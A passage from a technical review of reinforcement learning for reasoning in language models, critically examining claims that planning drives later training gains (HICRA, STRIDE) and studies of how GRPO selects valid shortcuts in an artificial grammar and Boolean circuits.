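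The formula's weakest assumption is that plans and steps are separate. A model that writes "let me check that" and catches a slip has used a planning phrase to fix an execution error. Checking raises the effective value of q, so learning to plan can also improve execution. A good choice of method can also cut a solution from 20 steps to 5. At q = 0.90, that raises the chance of getting through all the steps from 12% to 59% without any improvement in arithmetic. A model could therefore benefit a great deal from better planning while its execution is still poor, and the order of the phases would depend on which improvement appeared more often in the base model's rollouts.

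## Does planning drive the later gains?

Besides the match between semantic entropy and accuracy, Wang and colleagues offer two stronger kinds of evidence that planning drives the later gains. They sorted failed rollouts by what went wrong, and they built a training algorithm that gives planning tokens extra credit. The results suggest that planning matters in Qwen models, but they provide little evidence that it replaces execution as the main source of gains partway through a run. Researchers who measured execution separately found that it improves too.

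### Sorting failures by cause

Wang and colleagues read some failed rollouts by hand and settled on four possible causes: the response had little to do with the problem, contained a low-level slip such as a wrong substitution, followed a flawed high-level plan, or had an acceptable answer after all. GPT-4o then compared each failed rollout with a reference solution and picked the main cause. The team grouped the results into planning errors and all others. In every model they plot, planning errors fell by more than other errors during training, and they conclude that reinforcement learning helps mainly by correcting strategy.

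Comparing error counts before and after training favours whichever kind of error was more common at the start. Suppose 60 of 100 rollouts fail because of planning and 20 for other reasons. If training halves both kinds of error, planning errors fall by 30 and the others by 10, even though the model has improved equally at both.

The labels are also broad. GPT-4o's instructions count conceptual errors and missing self-critique as planning, so a rollout with an unchecked arithmetic error could go in either group. The paper reports no comparison of these labels with human ones. If a failed rollout has an acceptable answer, the answer extractor probably misread it, so the "other" group may mix format failures with real mistakes.

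The result for Qwen2.5-7B-Base is the hardest to reconcile with the two-phase account, because its other errors did not fall at all. If the model had become reliable at execution early in the run, its execution errors should have dropped. Wang and colleagues reply that execution may have improved without producing more correct answers, because a wrong plan fails even when the model executes it perfectly.

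The reply is plausible, and the previous section's product of planning and execution shows how it could work. The numbers here are invented.

| | Start of run | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good plan | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Chance of carrying out a good plan correctly | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rollouts that fail because of the plan | 70% | 40% |
| Rollouts that fail because of execution | 15% | 15% |

The model becomes much better at execution, but execution errors stay at 15% of rollouts because the share of rollouts with a sound plan rises from 30% to 60%. Among rollouts with a sound plan, the rate of execution errors falls from 50% to 25%.

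But the reply creates another problem for the theory. If strategy was holding Qwen2.5-7B-Base back while its execution was improving, then execution was not the bottleneck early in that run. The error analysis also focuses on how far each kind of error falls, but to support the phases it would have to show that execution errors fall first.

### An algorithm that favours planning tokens

Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment (HICRA) is a small change to GRPO. It leaves the advantage A of execution tokens alone and raises that of planning tokens:

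planning-token advantage = A + 0.2 × |A|

Wang and colleagues use a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If half the rollouts in a group are right, each right one has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. In this case, HICRA adds 0.1 to both advantages for planning tokens, making them +0.6 and −0.4, so it rewards these tokens more when the answer is right and penalises them less when it is wrong.

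The table gives HICRA's lead over GRPO in percentage points, calculated from the paper's scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Average | Best benchmark | Worst benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +4.1 | AIME 2024, +6.1 | OlympiadBench, +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | +3.8 | AMC 2023, +8.4 | Minerva, +1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode off | +2.9 | AMC 2023, +5.7 | MATH-500, +0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +2.1 | AIME 2025, +5.1 | OlympiadBench, −0.7 |
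| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.5 | AMC 2023, +2.1 | Minerva, −1.4 |

HICRA's gains over GRPO are fairly consistent for Qwen and close to zero for Llama. Some of the largest partly reflect a weak GRPO run. On AMC 2023, GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Base's score from 46.9% to 46.7%. With the vision-language model MiMO-VL, HICRA's 7.0-point lead on MathVista, a visual benchmark, includes 3.3 points that the model lost under GRPO. With the other vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, HICRA's lead ranged from −0.6 to +2.9 points.

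The scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Base also look odd. Wang and colleagues compare HICRA with Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), another team's training recipe, and report identical scores for the two on four of the six benchmarks: 18.8 on AIME 2024, 14.8 on AIME 2025, 80.2 on MATH-500 and 45.9 on OlympiadBench. Two separately trained models would rarely match to a tenth of a point on four tests, so one row may contain a copying error. Both rows are still in the third version of the preprint. Even if the scores are correct, HICRA leads ORZ by only 0.3 points on average, because of its score on AMC 2023.

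Zhao, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, ran HICRA as a baseline for their own algorithm. They averaged accuracy over 64 runs and found that HICRA beat GRPO by 0.4 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.4 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.8 on Qwen3-4B-Base. Wang and colleagues had reported a lead of 4.1 points on Qwen3-4B-Base. The two studies used different training problems, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Still, this partial replication suggests that Wang and colleagues made too strong a claim when they wrote, in the abstract of the conference version, that HICRA "significantly outperforms strong baselines".

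### What HICRA's gains can show

Extra credit for planning phrases might help only because any change to the advantages could help. According to a summary of the conference version, Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Base by giving the extra credit to random word sequences as a placebo. They also tried giving it to high-entropy tokens.

| Tokens that get the bonus | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
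|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 16.3 | 11.4 |
| Random word sequences | 14.6 | 9.3 |
| High-entropy tokens | 15.8 | 11.4 |
| Strategic grams (HICRA) | 18.8 | 14.8 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that the choice of phrases matters, because the placebo softens penalties in the same lopsided way as HICRA but does worse than GRPO. Another control, which rewarded entropy on all tokens, made the model less predictable but left it at 57.4% on MATH-500, barely above the untrained 55.6%, so more randomness doesn't explain the gains either. However, HICRA's lead over the placebo is only one or two AIME problems, and its two scores in this table are among the four that match ORZ's. Random word sequences are also easy to beat, because many of them would be specific to one problem, while strategic grams recur across problems. A tougher placebo would use stock phrases that are just as common but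 don't steer the solution, such as "the final answer is".

Wang and colleagues also report that HICRA keeps semantic entropy, the variety of planning phrases, higher than GRPO does, and that higher entropy goes with better accuracy. The algorithm itself produces some of the extra variety. If a phrase appears once in every rollout of a group of eight, and half the rollouts are right, GRPO gives it four pushes of +0.5 and four of −0.5, which cancel out. HICRA gives it four of +0.6 and four of −0.4, which add up to +0.8, so training encourages the phrase even though it made no difference to the result. Because 0.6 is 1.5 times 0.4, HICRA discourages a planning phrase on balance only when wrong rollouts use it more than 1.5 times as often as right ones.

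HICRA therefore keeps in use phrases that GRPO would have made rarer, and semantic entropy measures variety among the phrases on the same list. The extra variety isn't guaranteed, since the bonus could also help one frequently used phrase displace the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, semantic entropy moved in opposite directions under HICRA and GRPO.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor Llama results to HICRA needing a model that can already execute its plans. This fits their theory, but the models' starting scores offer little support for it. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 50.2% on MATH-500 and 4.2% on AIME 2024, while Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored 55.6% and 3.5%. Despite these similar scores, HICRA reportedly gained 3.8 points over GRPO on Qwen and only 0.5 on Llama. Llama may still be worse at execution, since benchmark accuracy also depends on planning and format, but the team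 did not measure execution separately.

HICRA's success would not establish the order of the phases, because the algorithm uses the same bonus throughout the run. Extra credit for planning could help just as much if planning and execution improved together from the first step. Varying when the bonus starts and stops would be more informative. If the two-phase account is right, a bonus that starts once execution has levelled off should produce most of the gain, and one that stops at that point should help little or even do some harm.

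### Whether the phrases measure planning

All of this evidence except the error analysis relies on a list of strategic grams, and some entries have little to do with strategy. The entry "## step" is part of a heading, and "rewrite the equation" describes a routine operation. The words "maybe", "perhaps" and "hmm" may just signal doubt.

Response length further complicates the use of semantic entropy. Suppose short solutions contain two planning phrases, "the problem asks for" and "we can use", once each, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If training makes the model go over each solution a second time, adding "let me verify" and "wait" once each, all four phrases are equally common and the entropy is 2 bits. The entropy would rise even if the second pass never changed an answer. Computing it on the same number of tokens at each checkpoint would remove part of this effect, but if those tokens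 always came from the start of the solution, they would leave out checks that come late.

Phrases that are common in correct solutions may be just as common in incorrect ones. In *STRIDE*, Zhao and colleagues compared correct and incorrect solutions and found that they share many of their frequent tokens. The shared high-entropy tokens, which include words of transition, checking and doubt, appear about equally often in both. Correct solutions did contain more words of derivation and verification, while incorrect ones contained more words of uncertainty. A count of planning phrases that pools all of these could therefore rise whether reasoning is getting better or worse.

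The STRIDE algorithm tries to tell helpful phrases from harmful ones. For each phrase g, it compares how often g occurs in the right and wrong rollouts for the same problem:

score(g) = log [(frequency in right rollouts + δ) / (frequency in wrong rollouts + δ)]

δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the algorithm caps the score to keep rare phrases from getting extreme values. Ignoring δ, a phrase with a frequency of 0.6 in correct rollouts and 0.3 in incorrect ones scores log 2 ≈ +0.69. The score is 0 for a phrase that is equally frequent in both, whereas HICRA would favour that phrase if it were on the list. STRIDE adds the score to the advantage only when the phrase's average token entropy is high enough, to leave out routine text.

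STRIDE beat HICRA by 2.2 to 2.7 points on average in the three models that Zhao and colleagues tested. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, STRIDE averaged 44.7%, but this fell to 42.2% without the comparison of right and wrong rollouts, almost the same as HICRA's 42.0%. This suggests that training benefits from emphasizing the phrases that go with right answers, and not simply from more emphasis on steering phrases. The link between phrases and right answers is still a correlation, because a phrase may be common in right solutions only because the model writes it when a problem is going well.

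*SCAD* (2026), a study of agents, reports a similar result. It gives a planner's decisions separate credit from the work of the models that carry them out. Multiplying all the planner's advantages by 1.6 raised accuracy only from 44.32% to 44.61%, averaged over three seeds. Accuracy rose to 46.10% when credit depended on the particular decision and the history before it. The tasks are not mathematics problems, and the multiplier, unlike HICRA's bonus, strengthens penalties as well as rewards. Even so, a stronger planning signal helped little when it didn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

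Phrase lists also don't account for context. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models internally represent eight operations, including breaking a problem into parts, recalling a formula and doing arithmetic. The researchers used GPT-5 to label stretches of correct solutions by operation and trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to recognise the labels. When the same word occurred in two operations, its representations were mixed together in the early layers but separated by operation in the middle layers. The model may therefore represent a "so" that introduces a new approach quite differently from a "so" that introduces the next line of algebra.

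Word lists are still somewhat useful. For Qwen3-8B, classifiers that used only the words reached an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.937 for the probe. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random stretch with a given label above a random stretch without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) The labels are also imperfect, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 stretches. Jeong and colleagues did not test strategic grams or follow a training run, but probes like theirs could track operations across checkpoints without relying on fixed phrases.

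The probe could also detect an operation that the model was getting wrong. Its AUROC was 0.955 on stretches with factual errors, slightly below the 0.971 on comparable stretches without them. Detecting a kind of reasoning therefore doesn't show that the model is doing it well, so more planning text, however researchers identify it, can't by itself show that plans are getting better.

### Studies that separate planning from execution

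*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025), by Qin, Park and colleagues, offers a rival account. It divides mathematical problem solving into planning a sequence of steps, executing the steps correctly, and verifying whether a solution is right. The researchers found that GRPO mainly improved execution. Their trained models became more reliable on problems they already knew how to solve but struggled with fundamentally new ones, a difficulty the researchers attribute to weak planning. The same pattern appeared in an artificial task of finding a path through a tree of possible solutions, although there they also identified conditions under which reinforcement learning could overcome this difficulty.

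Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. When a model writes "let me verify" and catches an arithmetic slip, the phrase counts as planning under the strategic-gram measure, while Qin and colleagues would count the behaviour as verification or more reliable execution. Their result also fits the finding of Yue and colleagues that training makes success more reliable without widening the range of problems a model can solve. If the later gains came mainly from new strategies, one would expect that range to widen at least somewhat.

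Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, found gains in both strategy and calculation. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to calculate probabilities in networks of ten linked yes-or-no variables. Finding the probability of one variable usually requires summing over the possible values of others, which a model can do in one large sum or by removing the variables one or two at a time. Choosing between these methods is part of planning, and the arithmetic is execution.

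OpenAI's o4-mini labelled the method and any derivation errors in 80 responses for each type of question, before and after training. In the 7B and 32B models, training shifted the method towards removing variables gradually, especially on harder questions. The models also made fewer calculation errors and fewer derivation errors, such as treating two variables as independent when they weren't. The labels seem reasonably reliable, since the first author agreed with o4-mini on 37 of 40 labels for the method and 25 of 30 for errors.

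The change of method may have reduced calculation errors. Summing over three yes-or-no variables at once means adding eight products, and in a network of five variables each product can contain five probabilities. Lu and colleagues suggest that such sums give a model more chances to go wrong, so reinforcement learning trains it to avoid them. If so, execution errors influenced the choice of plan, and the new plan made execution easier. An error count that assigns each failure a single cause can't show this interaction.

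The 3B model changed its method in the opposite direction. Before training it attempted the sums but rarely got them right, and afterward it usually wrote an answer with no working. The model evidently abandoned a sound method because it couldn't carry it out well enough to earn much reward. This is some of the best evidence that learning to plan depends on reliable execution, though the small model also derived many formulas wrongly. But Lu and colleagues labelled responses only before and after training, so they can't tell whether strategy or calculation improved first in the larger models.

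### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could measure planning and execution separately at every checkpoint by supplying one and testing the other. The model would attempt the same problems in three ways: on its own, with a correct plan in the prompt, and by writing only a plan, which a much stronger model carries out unchanged. The invented results below are what the two-phase account predicts, again assuming that accuracy equals the chance of a good plan times the chance of carrying it out.

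| Checkpoint | On its own | With a correct plan | Its plan, carried out by a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Step 100 | 24% | 80% | 30% |
| Step 500 | 51% | 85% | 60% |

Between the start and step 100, the model gets much better at carrying out a given plan, but the quality of its own plans doesn't change. After that, most of the improvement is in its plans. The last column should rise little throughout the run if Qin and colleagues are right, whereas the last two columns should rise together if planning and execution improve together. It would be hard to ensure that the stronger model doesn't repair bad plans, so the experiment would need some deliberately wrong plans as a check.

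Those measurements would show what improved and when, and a second experiment could test the cause. One run would set the advantage of planning tokens to zero, so that the reward never acts on them directly. Another run would do the same for an equal number of execution tokens with similar frequency and entropy. If better planning drives the later gains, the first run should keep up with ordinary GRPO early on and then fall behind. The second run should lag more than the first early on.

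Researchers could also choose the tokens for such a test by their effect on a solution's outcome, instead of from a list of phrases. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) finds influential tokens with a counterfactual test, and includes a control run that gives every token a random weight. After a similar test, researchers could sort the influential tokens into planning and execution by their context. They would also have to check that planning stayed the same in the first run, since updates to execution tokens change the parameters that produce the plans.

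## Simple rewrites first, compressed procedures later

It is hard to tell when a model starts to plan, because phrase lists and automated judges can both mislabel a step in a mathematical solution. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, 2026) avoided this problem by training a model on an artificial language, where a program can classify every step the model writes. The model first got better at applying single rules and later learned to merge several rules into one step. The evidence for this order is unusually clear, but the set-up encouraged it, because 40% of the training problems were too long to solve one rule at a time.

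### An artificial language with known rules

Each rule in the language lets one letter become a string of two to six letters. Suppose a can become bc, b can become dff, and c can become ae. Applying a rule forwards is an expansion, and applying it backwards is a contraction, so ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a. No two rules produce the same string, so a matching string always contracts to the same letter. The paper's grammar has 20 letters with one to three rules each, and the printed example has 38 rules.

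With the rules above, the word bae reduces to a in two steps. First ae contracts to c, leaving bc, and then bc contracts to a. A model could also write bae → a as a single step. Abdulsalam and colleagues sort contractions into four kinds.

| Kind | Example | What the move does |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | ae → c | Applies one rule |
| Macro | bae → a | Does the work of ae → c and then bc → a |
| Parallel | dffae → bc | Applies dff → b and ae → c at the same time |
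| Spurious | bae → d | Matches no combination of rules |

The model writes each step as the word before the move, the move itself and the word after it, as in `bae | 1 2 C c>ae | bc`. (The numbers give the positions of the replaced letters, counting from zero.)

The team pretrained a 12-layer Transformer from scratch on random chains of 5 to 50 steps. Each step was a single valid expansion or contraction, so the pretraining data contained no macros or parallel moves. The chains had no goal. Each contraction had four times the weight of an expansion, so in a word that allowed three expansions and one contraction, the contraction had a 4/7 (57%) chance of coming next.

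For the reinforcement learning run, the team repeatedly expanded a target letter into a long word, which the model had to contract back to the target. The reward was 1 if the steps were in the right format, each step started from the word produced by the previous step, and the last word was the target, and 0 otherwise. The checker did not test whether the steps followed the grammar, so a spurious move did not lower the reward if the solution still ended on the right letter.

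Responses could have at most 256 tokens. At Difficulty 1, the shortest solution made of primitive contractions fits within this limit. At Difficulty 2 it is one step too long, at Difficulty 3 two steps too long, and so on up to Difficulty 5. A model that uses only primitive contractions therefore cannot solve problems above Difficulty 1. The training problems were 60% Difficulty 1, 20% Difficulty 2 and 20% Difficulty 3.

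### The order in which the moves appear

Early in the GRPO run, successful solutions consisted mostly of primitive contractions. Macros started to become more common around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered primitive contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel moves appeared later than macros and became steadily more common.

The transition between the phases therefore lasts about 7,500 iterations, and the crossover point depends on whether one counts moves or the work they do. Each macro replaces at least two primitive contractions, so, leaving parallel moves aside, macros do at least half of the work once they make up a third of the moves. Measured by work, macros overtook primitive contractions before iteration 12,500.

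In the early phase, the model may partly have been learning what the task was. Pretraining had taught it to mix expansions and contractions, while the new task rewarded contracting all the way. If the model chose a contraction 57% of the time, it would write ten in a row in only 0.4% of attempts. Learning to stop expanding would make primitive contractions more common even if the model applied each rule no better than before, much as learning to box its answers raises a model's mathematics score.

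The base model's results are consistent with this. The table shows how many of the 16 held-out problems at each difficulty the model solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

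Even with 1,024 attempts, the base model failed on 6 of the 16 problems at Difficulty 1, where single rules are enough, but it solved three problems at Difficulty 2 and one at Difficulty 3. Those solutions must have contained some kind of shortcut, valid or not, so the model sometimes skipped steps even before the run.

After GRPO, the model could reliably solve problems from the hardest groups within 16 attempts, although Abdulsalam and colleagues plot these results but don't give the values. The improvement came late in the run, as one would expect if macros caused it. The base model had 64 times as many attempts, so a lack of sampling is unlikely to explain the difference. But the comparison would be fairer if the base model had first learned to contract consistently.

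Macros may have come before parallel moves because of how the model writes its moves. It writes a contraction as one stretch of letters and one rule. A macro such as bae → a looks like an ordinary contraction with a longer string. A parallel move changes two places at once, so it is less like anything in pretraining.

Composed skills can also appear in a different order. *How does RL induce skill composition?* examines Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Models learned shallow, balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2), which has two independent parts, before deep, unbalanced ones such as 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)). They also kept struggling with expressions nested on the right, even at depths they could handle on the left. Independent parts therefore came early in Countdown but late in the grammar, although a Countdown model could write each part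 separately.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tracked when each macro first appeared and how often the model reused it. The number of new macros per checkpoint peaked around iteration 10,000. By the end, most macros in the model's solutions had appeared at earlier checkpoints. The team concludes that the model built up a stable repertoire.

Rising reuse of macros is weaker evidence for this shift than it looks, because reuse can rise even when a model's habits stay the same. If a model picks at random from 100 equally likely macros, then after 250 picks there is a 92% chance that the next one has already come up. The late peak in discoveries is better evidence, because a model with fixed habits would find most new macros at the start.

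The printed grammar allows only about 200 two-step macros, which a model could learn one by one. The held-out problems are new words, but the macros that solve them may have appeared in training. Good results on these problems therefore don't show that the model can work out a macro it has never used.

### How GRPO selects valid shortcuts

Since the checker doesn't test validity, the reward alone doesn't explain why the model came to prefer macros to spurious moves. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the preference to the way GRPO compares rollouts for the same problem.

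Take a group of G rollouts, of which n succeed. The mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G. The advantage of a success is therefore

A⁺ = (1 − n/G) / (√(n(G − n))/G) = √((G − n)/n)

and the advantage of a failure is

A⁻ = (0 − n/G) / (√(n(G − n))/G) = −√(n/(G − n))

Now take any feature of a solution, such as a particular macro, that appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the rollouts that contain it gives

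k⁺A⁺ + k⁻A⁻ = √(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

The square root is positive, so the sign depends only on the bracket. GRPO reinforces features that are more common among successes than failures and suppresses those that are more common among failures. This analysis leaves out clipping and the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and it assumes the update can raise or lower each feature independently.

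Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed. A macro appears in three successes and three failures, while a spurious move appears in two successes and nine failures.

| Feature | Share of successes | Share of failures | Difference | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | 3/4 | 3/12 | +0.50 | +3.46 |
| Spurious move | 2/4 | 9/12 | −0.25 | −1.73 |

GRPO makes the macro more likely and the spurious move less likely, even though two of the four successful solutions contain the spurious move. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which the team used for comparison, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes, so it would copy the spurious move.

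The actual runs used groups of only four rollouts, which makes the comparison much cruder. If one rollout in four succeeds and contains a spurious move, the difference is 1 − k⁻/3. This can't be negative, so that group never suppresses the move, however common it is among the failures. Only groups in which the move appears in a failure but not in the success can suppress it.

The results fit the explanation. RFT at first improved faster than GRPO, especially on easier problems, but then levelled off while GRPO kept improving. RFT also produced many steps that were not primitive contractions, but a large share of these were spurious throughout the run. GRPO produced fewer spurious moves and many more valid macros and parallel moves. The team concludes that GRPO's advantage came from selecting better shortcuts rather than trying more of them.

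But the formula doesn't fully explain why RFT fell behind. In the example, 11 of the 16 rollouts, or 69%, contain the spurious move, compared with 50% of the accepted solutions. A model that learned to match the accepted solutions exactly would use the move less often than before. Abdulsalam and colleagues also note in an appendix that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, RFT changes the model in the same direction as ordinary policy-gradient training. The gap must therefore come from small samples, repeated updates or some other difference between the methods.

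One such difference is the weight each problem gets. If all four rollouts for an easy problem succeed, RFT trains on all four, while GRPO gives them zero advantage and learns nothing from them. If only one rollout for a hard problem succeeds, RFT gets a single example, but GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +1.73. As the model masters Difficulty 1, a growing share of RFT's training data therefore comes from problems that need no shortcut. Removing groups with four successes from RFT's data would show how much this matters.

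Loss of variety is another possible cause. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with a form of RFT on mathematics problems. RFT again learned faster for roughly the first 100 to 200 iterations, then GRPO overtook it. They attribute the reversal to a rapid fall in token entropy when a model trains only on successes. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that entropy collapsed most severely when training left out all tokens with negative advantages.

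The high rate of spurious moves in the grammar suggests that the model was still exploring shortcuts during RFT. But the rate could also be high if the model kept repeating the same few moves. Counting the distinct spurious moves at each checkpoint would help distinguish a loss of variety from poor selection.

The final gap in mathematics was also much smaller. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Xiong and colleagues report an average accuracy of 52.3% with plain RFT, 56.1% with a version that added clipping and a correction for reusing samples, and 56.3% with GRPO. A simpler algorithm that learned from failures but did not compare rollouts within a group reached 53.9%, less than the modified RFT, so learning from failures is not always better than ignoring them. GRPO may have a larger advantage on the grammar because the hard problems there can't be solved without shortcuts that pretraining left out.

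### What the base model has to know

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested whether the later phase depends on what the model learned before the run. They varied the weight of contractions in pretraining, then ran the same reinforcement learning. With a low weight, the model never reliably developed macros or parallel moves. With higher weights, both appeared earlier and more often.

A higher weight makes contractions both more frequent and more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, the team built a control with about the same share of contractions as a model pretrained at weight 2, but with shorter runs. The control developed few macros and behaved much like a model pretrained at weight 1. Long runs of contractions evidently mattered more than the number of examples.

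This experiment is closer to a causal test of phases than the studies of planning phrases are. When the researchers strengthened an early skill (chaining contractions), a later one (merging them) appeared sooner. But a model that chains contractions well will also solve more problems at the start of the run, so fewer of its groups will provide no learning signal. Merging may have appeared sooner only because GRPO had more successes to learn from. Comparing models with the same initial success rate but different amounts of chaining would separate the two explanations.

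### Boolean circuits in a pretrained language model

The team tested whether the result extends to a pretrained language model by training Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND, OR and XOR. XOR, written ⊕, is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so B ⊕ B is always false. A step-by-step solution for the circuit A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) first reduces B ⊕ B to false, then reduces A ⊕ false to A. A macro reduces the whole circuit to A in one step.

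The team first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model the gates, the format and how to remove one gate at a time. The gates had meaningless names, and the variable names changed with every problem, so the model couldn't learn a macro as a fixed string. The team then ran GRPO with a reward for the final answer and a 128-token limit, and tested both versions on 200 held-out circuits.

Within 16 attempts, the GRPO model solved circuits that the fine-tuned model rarely solved within 1,024. The fine-tuned model had already learned the task and the basic steps, so this comparison is fairer than the one in the grammar. A program checked every step of the GRPO model's successful solutions and found no invalid steps.

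The table shows how often the GRPO model used four macros correctly on circuits where they applied. X and Y stand for any expression, ∧ for AND, ∨ for OR and ¬ for NOT. The fine-tuning data contained none of these macros.

| Macro | Needed during GRPO training | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
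| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model used the first two macros correctly with a different set of variables each time, so it had learned a general pattern. It also applied the pattern to the third macro, which no training problem had required. All three replace a part that is always true or always false and then remove the gate around it. The fourth, absorption, works differently, and the model never used it.

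Qwen3-4B failed on absorption even though it had probably seen this standard textbook law in pretraining. If GRPO had only brought out the model's existing knowledge of Boolean algebra, one might expect at least a few correct uses. The macros more likely came from GRPO training, although the unfamiliar gate names could have kept the model from recognising the law.

### How much the token limit matters

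At Difficulties 2 and 3, a solution must contain a shortcut to succeed within the limit, so the share of successes with a shortcut in the formula is 1. GRPO will therefore encourage shortcuts in general unless every failure also contains one, even though the reward has no explicit length term.

The same limit can produce the order of the phases. A group provides a signal only if it mixes successes and failures. With groups of four, about 4% of groups do so when the model solves a problem 1% of the time, compared with 34% at a success rate of 10% and 75% at 30%. Early in the run, nearly all of the signal therefore comes from Difficulty 1, where primitive contractions are enough. The harder problems begin to contribute once the model finds a shortcut by chance often enough. The order would then partly reflect the team's choice of limit and mix of problems.

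Macros could still develop without a tight token limit. If each primitive contraction succeeds 95% of the time, two in a row both succeed about 90% of the time, so a macro that replaces them and succeeds more often would raise accuracy. Repeating the run with enough tokens for every primitive solution would test this directly. If macros appeared much later or not at all, the limit would be the main cause of the second phase.

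The original GRPO formula divides by response length, which can also favour shorter solutions. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) shows that this division gives tokens in short correct answers a stronger push than tokens in long ones. This is unlikely to explain the macros, since Abdulsalam and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a batch instead. The 256-token limit is a more obvious source of pressure towards shorter solutions.

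Shorter responses don't necessarily contain compressed procedures, however. In the mathematics run in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), responses hit the token limit for about 2,000 steps and then settled at around 350 tokens. Models in that study tended to produce redundant text and correct themselves endlessly, so much of the reduction could have come from cutting repetition. With the grammar, a program can check whether a shorter solution skips valid steps or only leaves out clutter.

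A model can learn to combine skills without pressure to shorten its solutions. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that alter a string of text, for example by removing repeated letters. They then hid the definitions and trained the model to predict the result of applying one function after another. The test combined functions that the model had not practised combining.

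| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| RFT on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| GRPO on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training on single functions raised accuracy on those functions to about 90%, but the model still couldn't combine them well. It learned to do so only when the training problems required it. The grammar's over-limit problems may play the same role by requiring shortcuts. RFT also did badly with the functions, which suggests its weakness in the grammar doesn't depend on the token limit.

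### Whether a macro is a plan

Abdulsalam and colleagues describe macros as higher-level strategies and compare them to the lemmas and standard manoeuvres of mathematics. They relate their two phases to the shift from execution to planning phrases that Wang and colleagues found, but don't claim that language models must go through the same phases.

Macros remove steps, so solutions get shorter as the model gains skill. In contrast, solutions tend to get longer as planning phrases such as "let's try a different approach" spread, because these phrases add text and usually introduce more steps.

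A macro can also shorten a solution without changing the plan. Someone who solves 2x + 3 = 7 in one line uses the same method as someone who writes out the subtraction and division. In the earlier product of planning and execution, P(good plan) × qⁿ, a macro reduces n, the number of steps, which raises the chance of success as long as macros are about as reliable as single steps. Macros therefore look more like a late improvement in execution than like planning.

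Yuan and colleagues found something closer to a change in planning. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro to classify the model's failures on problems that combined three functions. Before GRPO training on pairs of functions, most responses either ignored the combination or misread its structure. Afterward, none ignored it, and mistakes in applying a single function became the most common failure, at 55% of responses. This reverses the usual account, because the model learned the structure of the solution while errors in individual steps remained. But these errors were counted only when the model got the structure right, so many may have been present before training.

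The grammar does require some planning, which the four kinds of move don't capture. In the printed example, j can become qsn and a can become qs. From qsn, the model can contract the whole word to j, or it can contract qs to a and get an, which no rule can contract. Both moves are valid primitive contractions, so the model has to look ahead to choose between them. A program could count the dead ends at each checkpoint from the solutions the model has already written, which would show when it learns to choose well.

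## Responses that shorten and then lengthen

Solutions in the artificial grammar got shorter as the model learned to merge steps, while answers in the runs with planning phrases got longer. *How LLMs Learn to Reason* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports runs in which correct answers do both, getting shorter while accuracy climbs fast and then longer while it climbs slowly, so a plot of their average length looks like a V. (The first author is not the Hu of the survey, and the revised version is titled *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*.)

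The team's explanation is that separate solutions join into one network. This happens in a toy model where the researchers can inspect every link. The evidence for language models is much weaker, because it consists of similar curves and an intervention whose early and late versions differed in more than their timing.

### Three systems with the same curve

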